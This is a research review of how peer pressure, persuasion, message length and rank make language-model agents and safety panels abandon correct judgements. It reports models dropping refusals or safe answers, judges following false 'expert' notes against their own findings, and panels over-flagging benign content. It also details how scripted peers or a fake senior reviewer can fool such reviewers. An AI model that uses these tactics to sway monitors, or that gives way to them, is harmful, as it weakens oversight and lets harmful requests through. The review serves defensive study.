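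The unanimous errors matter most for a veto, which fails only when every copy complies. If the additional unanimous errors were cases of complying with harmful requests, a veto would fail more often after debate than after private reflection. But the published rates combine complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and deceiving, so they don't show whether this is the case.

A breakdown of the Qwen results by question type suggests that plainly harmful requests contributed little to the increase in unanimity, because the copies already agreed on them. The increase was largest on moral dilemmas. Wrong majorities strengthened most on the deception scenarios. The same breakdown shows no gain in accuracy for any type of safety question, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5-point gain in the table.

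Peers also had less influence on safety questions than on others. On Qwen, a full message from disagreeing peers multiplied the ratio by 3.4 on safety questions and by 17 on knowledge questions. Their answers alone multiplied it by only 1.3 on safety questions, so a copy that says it would comply has little effect on one that refuses unless it also gives its reasons.

The copies chose between options such as "comply" and "refuse", and never had to write the harmful text. A copy that picks "comply" might still refuse when asked to write it. The experiment therefore shows that debate changes stated decisions about safety, but not whether it raises or lowers harmful compliance.

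### Peers from the same group

In a system built from copies, a prompt may tell each agent that the others are the same model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether such labels affect conformity. They gave 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters nine factual and reasoning tasks, none of which included requests that a model should refuse. Each model saw seven scripted peers give the same wrong multiple-choice answer, and the researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own.

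With no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the prompt placed the peers in the model's own group and 7.6% when it placed them in another group. These are averages over three kinds of label: an arbitrary colour, AI or human, and model family. Humans reacted much more strongly in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, where conformity was 32% without labels, 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with an opposing one.

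The family label is the closest match to a group of copies. Labelling peers as the model's own family raised conformity from 13.3% to 16.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). It becomes significant if the smallest Llama model is left out, but dropping a model after seeing its results gives only weak evidence. Peers labelled as a different family had significantly less influence, with conformity at 6.9%. A mixed group might therefore conform less, as long as the prompt names each agent's family. But the models discounted the other family's answers because of the label, and would presumably have done the same when those answers were right.

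One correct peer among the seven did not help on average. Without group labels, conformity was 13.3% with no such ally and 14.1% with one, a change that could be chance. The ally's group made some difference:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Own group, step-by-step reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
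| Other group, step-by-step reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to follow the majority. A copy that refuses could likewise make the others more likely to follow a majority that complies if they treat it as an outsider, though nobody has tested this with refusals.

Hussain and Nielbo, by contrast, found that a correct dissenter cut conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on general-knowledge questions. Their models were larger on average, and their groups had four peers instead of seven, so a single dissenter made up more of the group. Both differences probably matter. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, all four models of 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less with one ally, while several smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models conformed much less only as the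 allies approached a majority.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% when there were no group labels, and it removed most of the group effects. The own-group and other-group averages no longer differed significantly from the unlabelled rate. But an ally from the model's own group still weakened the influence of a wrong majority from the other group. Most current models reason before they answer, so group labels may affect them less, although a developer who limits reasoning to save money could bring the effects back.

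Labels claiming good safety training affected conformity more than group labels did. When the prompt described a majority that had answered wrongly as safety-aligned or safety-audited and gave the model no such status, conformity rose to 19.6%. When it described the majority as lacking that status, conformity fell to 6.2%. The questions were still factual, but a system that introduces its agents as safety experts might make them more likely to adopt each other's mistakes.

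### How local conformity becomes a cascade

A cascade starts when a few early answers sway the agents that read them, and those agents' answers then put more pressure on the rest. Hu (*One Axis, No Brake*, 2026) studied groups of 6 to 24 agents that revised their answers to multiple-choice questions after seeing their peers' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups reached the correct consensus 71–100% of the time when most agents began with the right answer, but only 0–32% of the time when most began with a wrong one. Adding agents made no difference, and a mixture of models did worse than its best member. In most cases, the agents that started with the right answer were outvoted, though each setting had at most about 21 cases.

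Hu fitted a simple model to the behaviour of individual agents and estimated that the tipping point is 36–39% of agents starting with the right answer. No one has measured a tipping point for refusals. If one exists, it would matter most for the gap prompts described in the previous section, where most copies comply from the start and discussion would tend to remove the remaining refusals.

When agents act one after another, the earliest have the most influence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had groups of 720 agents recommend songs from a list of 48, with each agent seeing how many recommendations every song already had. For each of 13 models, eight groups saw the songs in random order and another eight saw them with the most recommended first. In the ranked groups, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices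 predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among agents who chose independently did.

In an earlier experiment with people, the popularity of songs moved back over time towards what people chose independently in 15 of 16 groups. The groups of agents showed no consistent correction, though models that reasoned before choosing followed the crowd less. The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics, whereas the people listened to music, and because there is no right answer to which song is best.

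How quickly a cascade spreads depends on which agents read which others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, connected seven agents in different ways and had them judge whether news claims were true. Each agent gave a judgement and a confidence, and a formula then set its next position by weighing its own view against its neighbours' views. In one setting, an agent's own view had a weight of 0.75 and each neighbour's had 0.25.

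Dense networks agree faster because each agent reads more answers that can outweigh its own. Suppose all agents are equally confident. In a ring where each agent reads two neighbours, an agent that disagrees with both keeps its view, because its own answer has a weight of 0.75 and theirs have a combined weight of 0.5. If it reads all six others and they all disagree with it, their combined weight is 1.5 and it switches. In the full network, an agent needs at least two others on its side to keep its view.

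With GPT-4o, increasing each agent's neighbours from two to six cut the average time to consensus from 5.1 rounds to 3.4 and raised accuracy from 79% to 85%, but the agents also made more errors with high confidence. Minority views lasted longer when connections were sparse. The formula caused part of the conformity, so the results reflect the network more than the models.

Han and colleagues also tested networks in which a central agent reads the others' answers and decides. A GPT-4o agent at the centre of a mixed group was right 82% of the time, compared with 77% for a GPT-3.5 agent at the centre of the same mixture. The central agent agreed more often with agents running on the same model as itself. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies share errors and would often agree without reading one another. This design is risky for refusals because a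 central agent that complies can override every refusal it reads.

Agents that go along with a group may still hold their original view. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes groups in which 80% of the agents privately opposed the position under discussion. Afterwards, the agents privately underestimated the share opposed by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Three of the eight models conformed in more than 83% of cases even when their prompts didn't mention support in the group or ask them to fit in.

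*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of an agent's original premise in the model's internal activity after the agent gave in to its peers. In three of four models, the trace was at least a third as strong as in agents whose peers agreed with them. In Llama, which gave in 90% of the time, the trace had almost disappeared by the main measure. The comparison uses different questions for different models, and the paper reports it only as an observation. If refusals work similarly, a vote taken after discussion could miss refusals that some copies would still give in private.

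### Better judgement or more stubbornness

A fix for conformity should make a copy reject its peers' wrong answers without also rejecting their correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo measured both *resistance*, the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity*, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right.

Five ways of asking for an immediate answer each raised resistance but lowered receptivity. They included a persona meant to encourage independence, an added dissenter and an instruction to reflect. On general-knowledge questions, the reflection instruction raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. An instruction to judge only on the merits, written specifically to avoid this trade-off, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. These methods made the models less likely to change their answers,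 but no better at judging their peers.

Having the model work through the problem before answering did better, but only in subjects where it could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in those subjects, while neither changed much in subjects that depend on recall. Working through a problem gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. A model can sometimes work out whether a request is harmful in this way, for example by checking it against a written policy, but none of these experiments tried that.

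Hu explains that blocking only the bad changes afterwards is difficult because a change makes an answer worse exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter has to identify which first answers were right. The best signals from the models, such as their stated confidence and internal activity, separated right from wrong first answers with a score of 0.64 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hu estimates that a filter would need about 0.96 to prevent the wrong consensus. Directly altering the models' internal activity made them change their answers more or less often, but good and bad changes rose and fell together. Showing a model a divided panel instead of a unanimous wrong one cut changes away from correct answers by more than half.

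With refusals, unlike factual questions, a system can use a cruder rule that doesn't require knowing which copy is right. It lets copies change from complying to refusing but ignores changes in the other direction. Soffer and colleagues recommend recording each agent's answer before it sees any others. If the system also treats every recorded refusal as final, discussion can't undo the veto. In the invented example, the system would then comply with at most 2.7% of harmful requests but refuse at least 14.3% of harmless ones.

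## Safety panels whose members all read the same message

Many systems use a *panel* of models to screen requests or draft answers. Each member judges whether the content is safe, and the system blocks the content if enough members flag it. A panel raises a *false alarm* when it flags benign content, and makes a *harmful miss* when it passes harmful content. When a panel screens requests, false alarms are over-refusals, and harmful misses make harmful compliance possible. A majority vote can correct one member's mistake, but members often read the same text before they vote, such as a summary, a discussion history or a note from an earlier check, and that text can mislead all of them at once.

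### Six reviewers and six scripted peers

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested this with six open models. Two were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the other four were models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They took 200 items from each of six safety datasets. The items include requests, model responses, conversation turns and descriptions of everyday actions, so "unsafe" can mean harmful, toxic or immoral.

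Each reviewer first judged an item alone, then again after reading an inserted message. In the main condition, the message showed six named peers all giving the wrong label ("unsafe" for a benign item, "safe" for a harmful one) without reasons. The peers' answers were scripted, and no reviewer saw another reviewer's vote. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six reviewers did, so a tie let the item through.

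A reviewer might change its verdict because it gets the same question twice, or because the prompt mentions other people. To control for this, Hu and Qu used six *silent peers*, who were present but abstained. Comparing wrong peers with silent peers removes the effect of the second question and the six extra lines. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the wrong label, because the silent peers also had no names and their lines were worded differently.

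| Before judging, reviewers read | False alarms, average reviewer | False alarms, panel | Panel rate if errors were independent | Harmful misses, average reviewer | Harmful misses, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% | – | – |
| Silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

When the peers were wrong, the panel flagged all 1,483 benign cases (some items appear up to three times, with different random seeds). One was a question about the best way to gut a fish, which all six reviewers had called safe when they judged it alone.

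In the control, silent peers raised the average reviewer's false alarms by 20 points. Without that control, the wrong peers would appear to have added 51 points instead of 31. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found a similar effect in a panel of seven models that judged whether computer code was correct. Asking the judges to look again, with no peers, raised unanimity by 79.6% as much as a round of debate did.

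### From reviewer errors to panel errors

Hu and Qu predicted the panel's rate using the binomial formula for independent votes, adapted so that each reviewer has its own false-alarm rate.

The panel flagged 100% of benign items because its reviewers had uneven false-alarm rates. If every reviewer had a rate of 87.5%, a majority would flag 97.1% of benign items. On the three datasets with a breakdown by model, five reviewers flagged almost every benign item after the wrong message, and only Qwen2.5-32B mostly kept to its earlier verdicts. Five reviewers that always flag and a sixth that flags a quarter of the time also average 87.5%, but their majority vote flags every item.

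The vote therefore failed because the message changed so many individual reviewers' judgments that the remaining reviewers could not outvote them. This did not require the reviewers' errors to become more correlated. The match at 100% is a weak test of this, since reviewers that always flag can't vary together, but the prediction was also within a point under silent peers. It was furthest off when the reviewers judged alone, where their errors had an average correlation of 0.33, making six reviewers equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes. Even so, the panel raised fewer false alarms than its average member.

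Choosing different panel members would not have helped. Across all 20 possible three-member panels, the average false-alarm rate after the wrong message was 99.6–100%.

Models switched more often as more peers gave the wrong label, with no clear threshold. On benign items that it had first judged safe, Qwen2.5-7B switched to "unsafe" 6% of the time when no peer gave a label, 29% with one wrong peer, 52% with four and 91% with six. Llama's rate rose from 44% with no peer label to 78% with one wrong peer. Mistral's results are hard to reconcile. It switched every time in this test, even when no peer gave a label, but in a separate test of the message's wording, its false-alarm rate with silent peers was only 22% on one of the same datasets.

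The reviewers gave way even on clear-cut items. They switched on 85.7% of the benign items they had scored 0 out of 10 for severity, and on 65.0% of those they had scored higher. On factual questions, by contrast, models conformed most when they were least able to check the answer.

### Pushes towards "unsafe" and towards "safe"

On harmful items, the peers that were wrong answered "safe". The average reviewer's rate of missing harmful items rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. The shared message therefore mostly caused over-refusal.

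To compare the two directions, Hu and Qu started from each reviewer's verdict under silent peers and looked at what happened when six peers asserted the opposite label, whether right or wrong. On the three datasets in this test, reviewers followed 75.3% of the pushes towards "unsafe" and 16.8% of the pushes towards "safe". The models differed widely:

| Reviewer | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
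|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% of 423 | 18.4% of 1,377 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% of 663 | 1.6% of 1,126 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% of 24 | 0% of 1,776 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% of 861 | 95.6% of 939 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5% of 733 | 17.2% of 1,067 |
| OLMo 2 7B | no cases | 0% of 1,800 |

Gemma and OLMo flagged nearly everything as soon as silent peers appeared, so they had almost no "safe" verdicts left to change. They also account for 44% of the cases in the "safe" direction. Without these two models, the gap is still large: the remaining models followed about 75% of pushes towards "unsafe" and 30% of pushes towards "safe". Llama and Mistral produce this gap, since neither Qwen model followed pushes towards "unsafe" much more often than pushes towards "safe". Safety training may make models readier to flag than to clear, but the experiment did not test why the directions differ.

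The table also shows why the panel missed so few harmful items. The panel misses an item only if at least three reviewers pass it, and only Qwen2.5-7B followed most pushes towards "safe". One reviewer that goes from catching nearly everything to missing nearly everything can raise the average miss rate of the six by about 16 points, enough to account for the whole increase, but the other five outvoted it. A panel made only of copies of Qwen2.5-7B would probably have lacked this protection, because every copy would tend to follow the same push.

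### One senior reviewer

In another condition, a single supposed senior reviewer told the models that harmful items were safe. Of the items each model had correctly flagged when alone, Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on 99.4%, Llama on 75.8%, Gemma on 32.7% and Qwen2.5-32B on 32.5%. Mistral and OLMo never changed theirs. When six ordinary peers had pushed towards "safe", Llama followed only 18.4% of the time and Gemma never did. The comparison is rough, because the senior reviewer's message was more emphatic and the two tests covered different items. But it suggests that the models' reluctance to clear content depends on who tells them it is safe.

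Hu and Qu give no panel result for this condition, but it can be estimated from the individual rates. If reviewers changed their verdicts independently and a tie let content through, the panel would miss about 44% of the harmful items that all six had caught alone, because at least three reviewers would pass them. If a tie blocked the content, the panel would miss about 8%. With an even number of reviewers, the tie rule can therefore matter more than the choice of one member.

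A system could not easily detect these changes from the models' confidence. When a reviewer switched verdicts, the probability it gave to its chosen label changed by an average of no more than 0.21, so it was often about as sure of the wrong verdict as it had been of the right one.

### How far the result carries

The scripted peers were unanimous and always wrong, which real peers seldom are. In a real panel, the fish question would have produced six messages saying "safe". The experiment measures how reviewers react to a misleading message, not how often they would receive one. It also covers only one exchange, in which the peers gave no arguments.

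The models only chose a label and never carried out a request, as in the debate experiment by Batra and colleagues. The rates therefore apply to systems in which a panel's verdict blocks or releases content, and can't be used to predict how agents that answer requests themselves would behave.

Most of the reviewers were also small models. Hu and Qu repeated the test with wrong peers on four OpenAI models, using up to 40 benign items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every item it had first judged safe. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o mini switched on 78–95% of such items, GPT-4.1 mini on 8–20%, and GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the four, on 12–58%. Silent peers changed fewer than 10% of verdicts in each of the four models, so their large effect on the open models may not generalize.

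Larger models with tools are susceptible too, at least when they judge whether a task has succeeded. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the record of an agent's work and the means to check it, such as running code or querying a database. They then added a note falsely stating that an expert had already found the opposite of the judge's verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In 67–75% of the cases where a Claude model switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one, it investigated and reached the right conclusion, but still gave the verdict in the note. On four of five datasets, notes saying the task had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes saying it had succeeded, which resembles the asymmetry in the safety panel.

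Instructions to ignore such pressure help only partly. After Qwen2.5-7B had changed its verdicts, Hu and Qu asked it to judge again with one of three added instructions. Telling it to think independently recovered 44% of the original verdicts, stressing accountability recovered 28%, and a control that only asked for vigilance recovered 19%. The ranking of the instructions varied between datasets, and the other models had too few suitable cases to test. In Brown and colleagues' study, a one-line warning reduced harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but the note then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

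### Collecting votes before the message

A more dependable remedy is to give each reviewer a separate context and collect the votes before anyone reads the shared message. In the first row of the panel results, where reviewers voted this way, the false-alarm rate was 21.6%, compared with 100% after the wrong message. But the message in that experiment never contained anything useful. A real discussion history might show that a harmless-looking request is part of a harmful plan, and a reviewer without it would miss this. Hu and Qu suggest either using separate contexts or giving less weight to votes that change sharply after a shared message, and say both still need direct testing.

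The closest test so far, *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used a single arbiter model instead of a majority vote. Five agents debated 100 questions for which the retrieved web pages contained both safe and hazardous advice, and the arbiter then decided. Single models working from the pages alone never adopted the hazardous advice. After three of the five agents had argued for it, the arbiter adopted it in every case with three of the four models tested and in 77% of cases with the fourth.

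In the protected version, the arbiter made a decision based on the pages before reading the debate. It then read a transcript without names or titles, and could change that decision only if the debate supplied new evidence. It adopted the hazardous advice in at most 2% of cases. When the researchers removed the early decision but kept the other steps, the worst rate was 16%. The full method's worst rate was 5% in that comparison, though it was 2% in the main results. So the early decision helps, but the other steps provide most of the protection. Merely telling the arbiter to resist pressure made 81% of its answers unusable when most agents argued for the hazardous advice.

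Single models handled every case safely from the pages alone, so an early commitment had little chance of locking in a mistake, though it could on harder cases. The pressure also made the arbiter accept hazardous advice, whereas the main effect in the safety panel was a bias towards caution. These agents argued over 15 turns, while the panel's scripted peers only stated a label, so the panel's bias may not hold when peers give reasons.

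Shu's code judges show another advantage of voting before discussion. After one round of reading one another's verdicts and reasons, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the exchange, the panel was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. A system that sends split votes to a human would have caught most of the errors before the discussion and none after three rounds. These figures cover the 291 of 600 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict throughout, and those programs were easier than the rest.

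A safety panel could record each member's vote before and after discussion, though nobody has tested which vote it should then follow. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) suggest a similar procedure for judges in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. A judge would first rate an answer without seeing the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes its rating. When they had models rate identical answers with and without the peer messages that had preceded them, the messages raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'.

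A fresh context does not by itself make a reviewer better. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to distinguish from the new session's score, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

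Giving reviewers separate contexts also does not remove the blind spots they share. Kohli's nine judges never saw one another's answers, yet when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

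## One persuasive or senior agent against a refusal

In the safety panel, a single message from a supposed senior reviewer made some models withdraw most of their correct flags, while others withdrew none. But panel members only label content and don't reply. In a conversation, an agent that would comply with a harmful request can argue with one that refuses, and either may change its answer. Which one gives way could depend on the arguments, the length and repetition of the messages, and the agents' rank. One agent can often get a small model to abandon a safe answer to a multiple-choice question. There is much less evidence that it can make a model carry out a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

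### The first pairing experiments

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, ran an early test with models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 families. Two agents each answered 100 hostile prompts, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's. The researchers instructed agents to be harmless, neutral or harmful, and ran some on an "uncensored" Llama, which had been further trained to undo much of its safety training. A classifier scored each answer's toxicity as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the text was offensive.

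| Agent | Partner | First answer | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uncensored Llama | None | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Harmful uncensored Llama | Harmless Llama chat | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Harmless Llama chat | Harmful uncensored Llama | 0.279 | 0.358 |
| Neutral davinci | Harmful davinci | 0.198 | 0.671 |
| Harmful davinci | Neutral davinci | 0.672 | 0.826 |

The harmful Llama's score fell by 0.194 with a harmless partner and by 0.094 when the agent revised its answer alone, so the partner accounts for only about half of the larger fall. The harmless Llama's score rose by 0.079 with a harmful partner. No condition had the harmless agent revise alone, so we can't tell how much of that rise the partner caused.

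Chern and colleagues also held one agent's answer fixed and let the other agent revise its own for five rounds. Harmful and harmless agents both moved towards a partner of the opposite kind, but the harmful agents moved further, mostly in the first two rounds. The paper shows these results in a graph, without exact figures.

The opposite happened when davinci, an older GPT-3 model, talked to a copy of itself. The neutral agent's toxicity more than tripled, and its harmful partner became more toxic too. The neutral agent's first answers had scored as low for toxicity as those of davinci agents instructed to be harmless (0.21 to 0.22), so a safe first answer did not indicate that the agent would stay safe.

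Toxicity is also a poor measure of harmful compliance, because polite instructions for a crime may score low. In one published example, a harmful agent read its partner's refusal and replaced a list of crimes with a warning about jail and fines, but it still offered to help. The revised answer would probably score as less toxic even though it wasn't a refusal.

### Arguments about safety questions

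Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested persuasion on safety questions. Nine models answered about 470 multiple-choice questions, each with one safe option. A model that chose the safe option then received three messages in a row in favour of an unsafe one, and a model that chose an unsafe option received three in favour of the safe one. The researchers had prepared the messages in advance, mostly with GPT-4o mini, so the messages could not be adapted to the model's replies. The table gives results for five of the models and the average for all nine.

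| Model | Safe answers abandoned | Unsafe answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Average of nine | 52.2% | 54.2% |

The models abandoned 79.3% of their correct answers on knowledge questions, but a smaller share of their safe answers. The first message had the largest effect. Newer versions of the small open models were easier to mislead than older ones. Mistral 7B, for example, abandoned 45.6% of its safe answers in version 0.2 and 66.5% in version 0.3.

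These rates compare each model with its own first answer. No condition gave a model neutral messages and then repeated the question, so some of the changes may come from repeated questioning. Such a control matters because silent peers alone were enough to raise false alarms in the safety panel. As in the debate experiment, the models only picked an option and never had to carry out a request.

If refusals behaved like these answers, the effect would depend heavily on the model. Suppose that one of three copies complies with a harmful request and sends messages like these to the two that refuse. A rule that blocks the request if any copy refuses would fail only if both of them switched to complying. If the two respond independently, this would happen in 1.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 89% with Llama 3.1 8B. If they always respond alike, as copies of one model might, it would happen in 12.5%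 and 94% of cases, respectively.

Tan and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to misleading messages. Instructing it to be cautious only reduced the share of safe answers it abandoned from 94.2% to 81.1%. Training it to reject misleading messages reduced that share to 0.7%, but the model then corrected only 1.2% of its unsafe answers. When it was trained both to reject misleading messages and to accept corrections, it abandoned 14.0% of its safe answers and corrected 70.3% of its unsafe ones. The instructions that Hussain and Nielbo tested mostly made models more stubborn, so training seems better able to make a model resist misleading messages while still accepting corrections. However, the training and test messages used the same kinds of appeal, and the model might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

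Recent models can also give way to deliberate persuasion. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that an agent instructed to persuade raised a reviewer's approval of flawed proposals by about 18 percentage points within eight turns. The reviewers included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The baseline conversations ended at the reviewer's first decision, but the persuasion runs continued after a rejection, so the persuader had more chances to win approval. The 18-point figure excludes the runs in which the persuader made false claims, which were more than half of the total; with all runs included, the effect was about 19 points. The reviewers were approving business, code and research proposals, and were not asked to carry out harmful requests themselves.

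### Visible reasoning, repetition and length

Messages with more reasoning are also longer, so the effects of argument and length are easy to confuse. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, separated them using factual questions. After one model answered correctly, another sent it a single message defending a wrong answer. Seven models played both roles, and three of them were tested with reasoning both on and off.

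The other model adopted the wrong answer 21 percentage points more often on average when the persuader included its reasoning in the message. It gave way less often if it reasoned before answering, by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible.

The researchers then replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text, in conversations where Hunyuan-7B tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B.

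| Text added to the message | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the question | 32.4% |

Most of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from its length. Adding 20 tokens of filler hardly changed the rate (47.0%), while adding 1,000 raised it to 67.8%. Content still mattered, because the other model's reasoning made the message less persuasive than no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to weak or conflicting arguments.

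Repetition had little effect when message length was held fixed. A long message that stated a clear conclusion once, surrounded by filler, succeeded about 73% of the time, and repeating the conclusion ten times succeeded at nearly the same rate. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, messages that only restated an answer were short, and the persuader sent three in a row. Across knowledge and safety questions combined, these bare assertions made the seven open models abandon 76.0% of their correct answers, at least as many as any message with supporting arguments. The two GPT models abandoned 32.2% after bare assertions and up to 40.9% when the messages gave reasons.

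The tests with filler used only one pair of small models, and Qwen2.5-7B had to answer with a single letter. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, though swapping them changed the rates but not the overall pattern. A model that reasons before it answers may be less sensitive to filler. Nobody has run the same test on refusals.

The result changes how to interpret the debate experiment by Batra and colleagues, in which full messages from disagreeing peers had more influence on safety questions than the peers' answers alone. The full messages were longer as well as better argued, so some of that influence may have come from length.

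Length matters more in a group because every agent reads the same conversation. If two agents each refuse in 40 tokens and a third argues for complying in 1,000, the third has written 93% of the discussion that the next agent reads. Refusals are often only a sentence or two, so the agents that refuse tend to write the least. The extra text can also affect refusals without persuading anyone. Hadeliya and colleagues found that irrelevant text alone made some models refuse more and others less.

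A long message may persuade a model more through its conclusion than through its reasoning. In one example that Zhao and colleagues examined inside Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the persuader's conclusion received about 20 times as much attention (the weight a model gives to earlier text as it writes) as each token of the explanation. When the researchers hid the conclusion but left the explanation, the model was no longer persuaded. This is suggestive, but high attention does not prove that a piece of text caused the answer, and hiding the conclusion also removed the answer that the message was promoting.

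Similar effects appear when one agent makes the final decision for a group. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues found that the deciding agent was less accurate when opposing agents were more capable or made longer arguments. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) varied message length from 30 to 300 words in debates with five open models. The judge, a copy of the same model as the debaters, sometimes chose a confidently stated falsehood over a true answer and was often very sure of its choice.

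Persuasion can also weaken as it passes from one agent to another. In one of Zhao and colleagues' chains, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases when it argued directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama 3 8B relayed the argument in its own words. On questions of opinion, a relay sometimes made the argument slightly more effective. One persuasive agent is therefore probably most dangerous when all the other agents read its original message.

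### Rank

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) measured whether rank changes compliance with unsafe requests. They gave two copies of a model the roles of people with unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. They used 14 such pairs of roles, and human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the character pairs they checked. One agent made an unsafe request, and the other replied in a conversation of up to 15 turns. The researchers compared conversations in which the requester outranked the responder with those in which the responder had the higher rank.

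| Model | Compliance with a lower-status requester | Compliance with a higher-status requester |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every model complied more often when the requester outranked it, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. This is a relative increase of about 30% to 60%, but more than 88% of unsafe requests still failed. Two of the gaps are uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists different rates for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, which would reduce their gaps to 1.8 and 1.1 points.

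The comparison can't show that seniority weakens refusals, because it had no condition in which both agents had equal status. The responders may instead have refused more firmly when the request came from someone below them. A developer who removed all ranks from a system might therefore see compliance fall, rise or stay the same.

GPT-5 judged whether each reply complied, counting partial compliance as compliance. In a sample checked by people, its verdicts matched theirs 80% of the time according to the paper's text and 83% according to its table, which lists 80% for the separate persuasion task. The judge and the human raters therefore disagreed on 17% to 20% of the sample, while rank changed only 2% to 4% of outcomes. Random errors would tend to hide a real effect of rank rather than create one. But the judge read the same conversations as the agents, and if the roles also influenced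 its verdicts, that could explain part of the measured effect.

GPT-5's compliance with a higher-status requester did not rise as the conversation went on. It was 7.6% at turn 5 and 7.1% at turn 15, and the gap between the two conditions barely changed. In a further comparison, larger models showed smaller gaps. Rank raised compliance by 3.3 points in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and made almost no difference in a 24-billion-parameter one.

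An instruction not to let a requester's rank justify complying with harmful requests reduced GPT-5's compliance to 0.2–0.3%, whether the requester had lower or higher status. With the same instruction, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 6.0% of harmful requests from a lower-status requester and 8.2% from a higher-status one. Vijjini and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so GPT-5 may also have refused more harmless requests.

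*Belief in Authority* (2026) distinguishes authority based on position, such as seniority, from authority based on expertise or on others' identification with a person. This distinction may help explain why the results on rank vary so much. The supposed senior reviewer in the safety panel strongly influenced some models, but Batra and colleagues found that a peer's past record influenced the other copies much more than the title of professor did.

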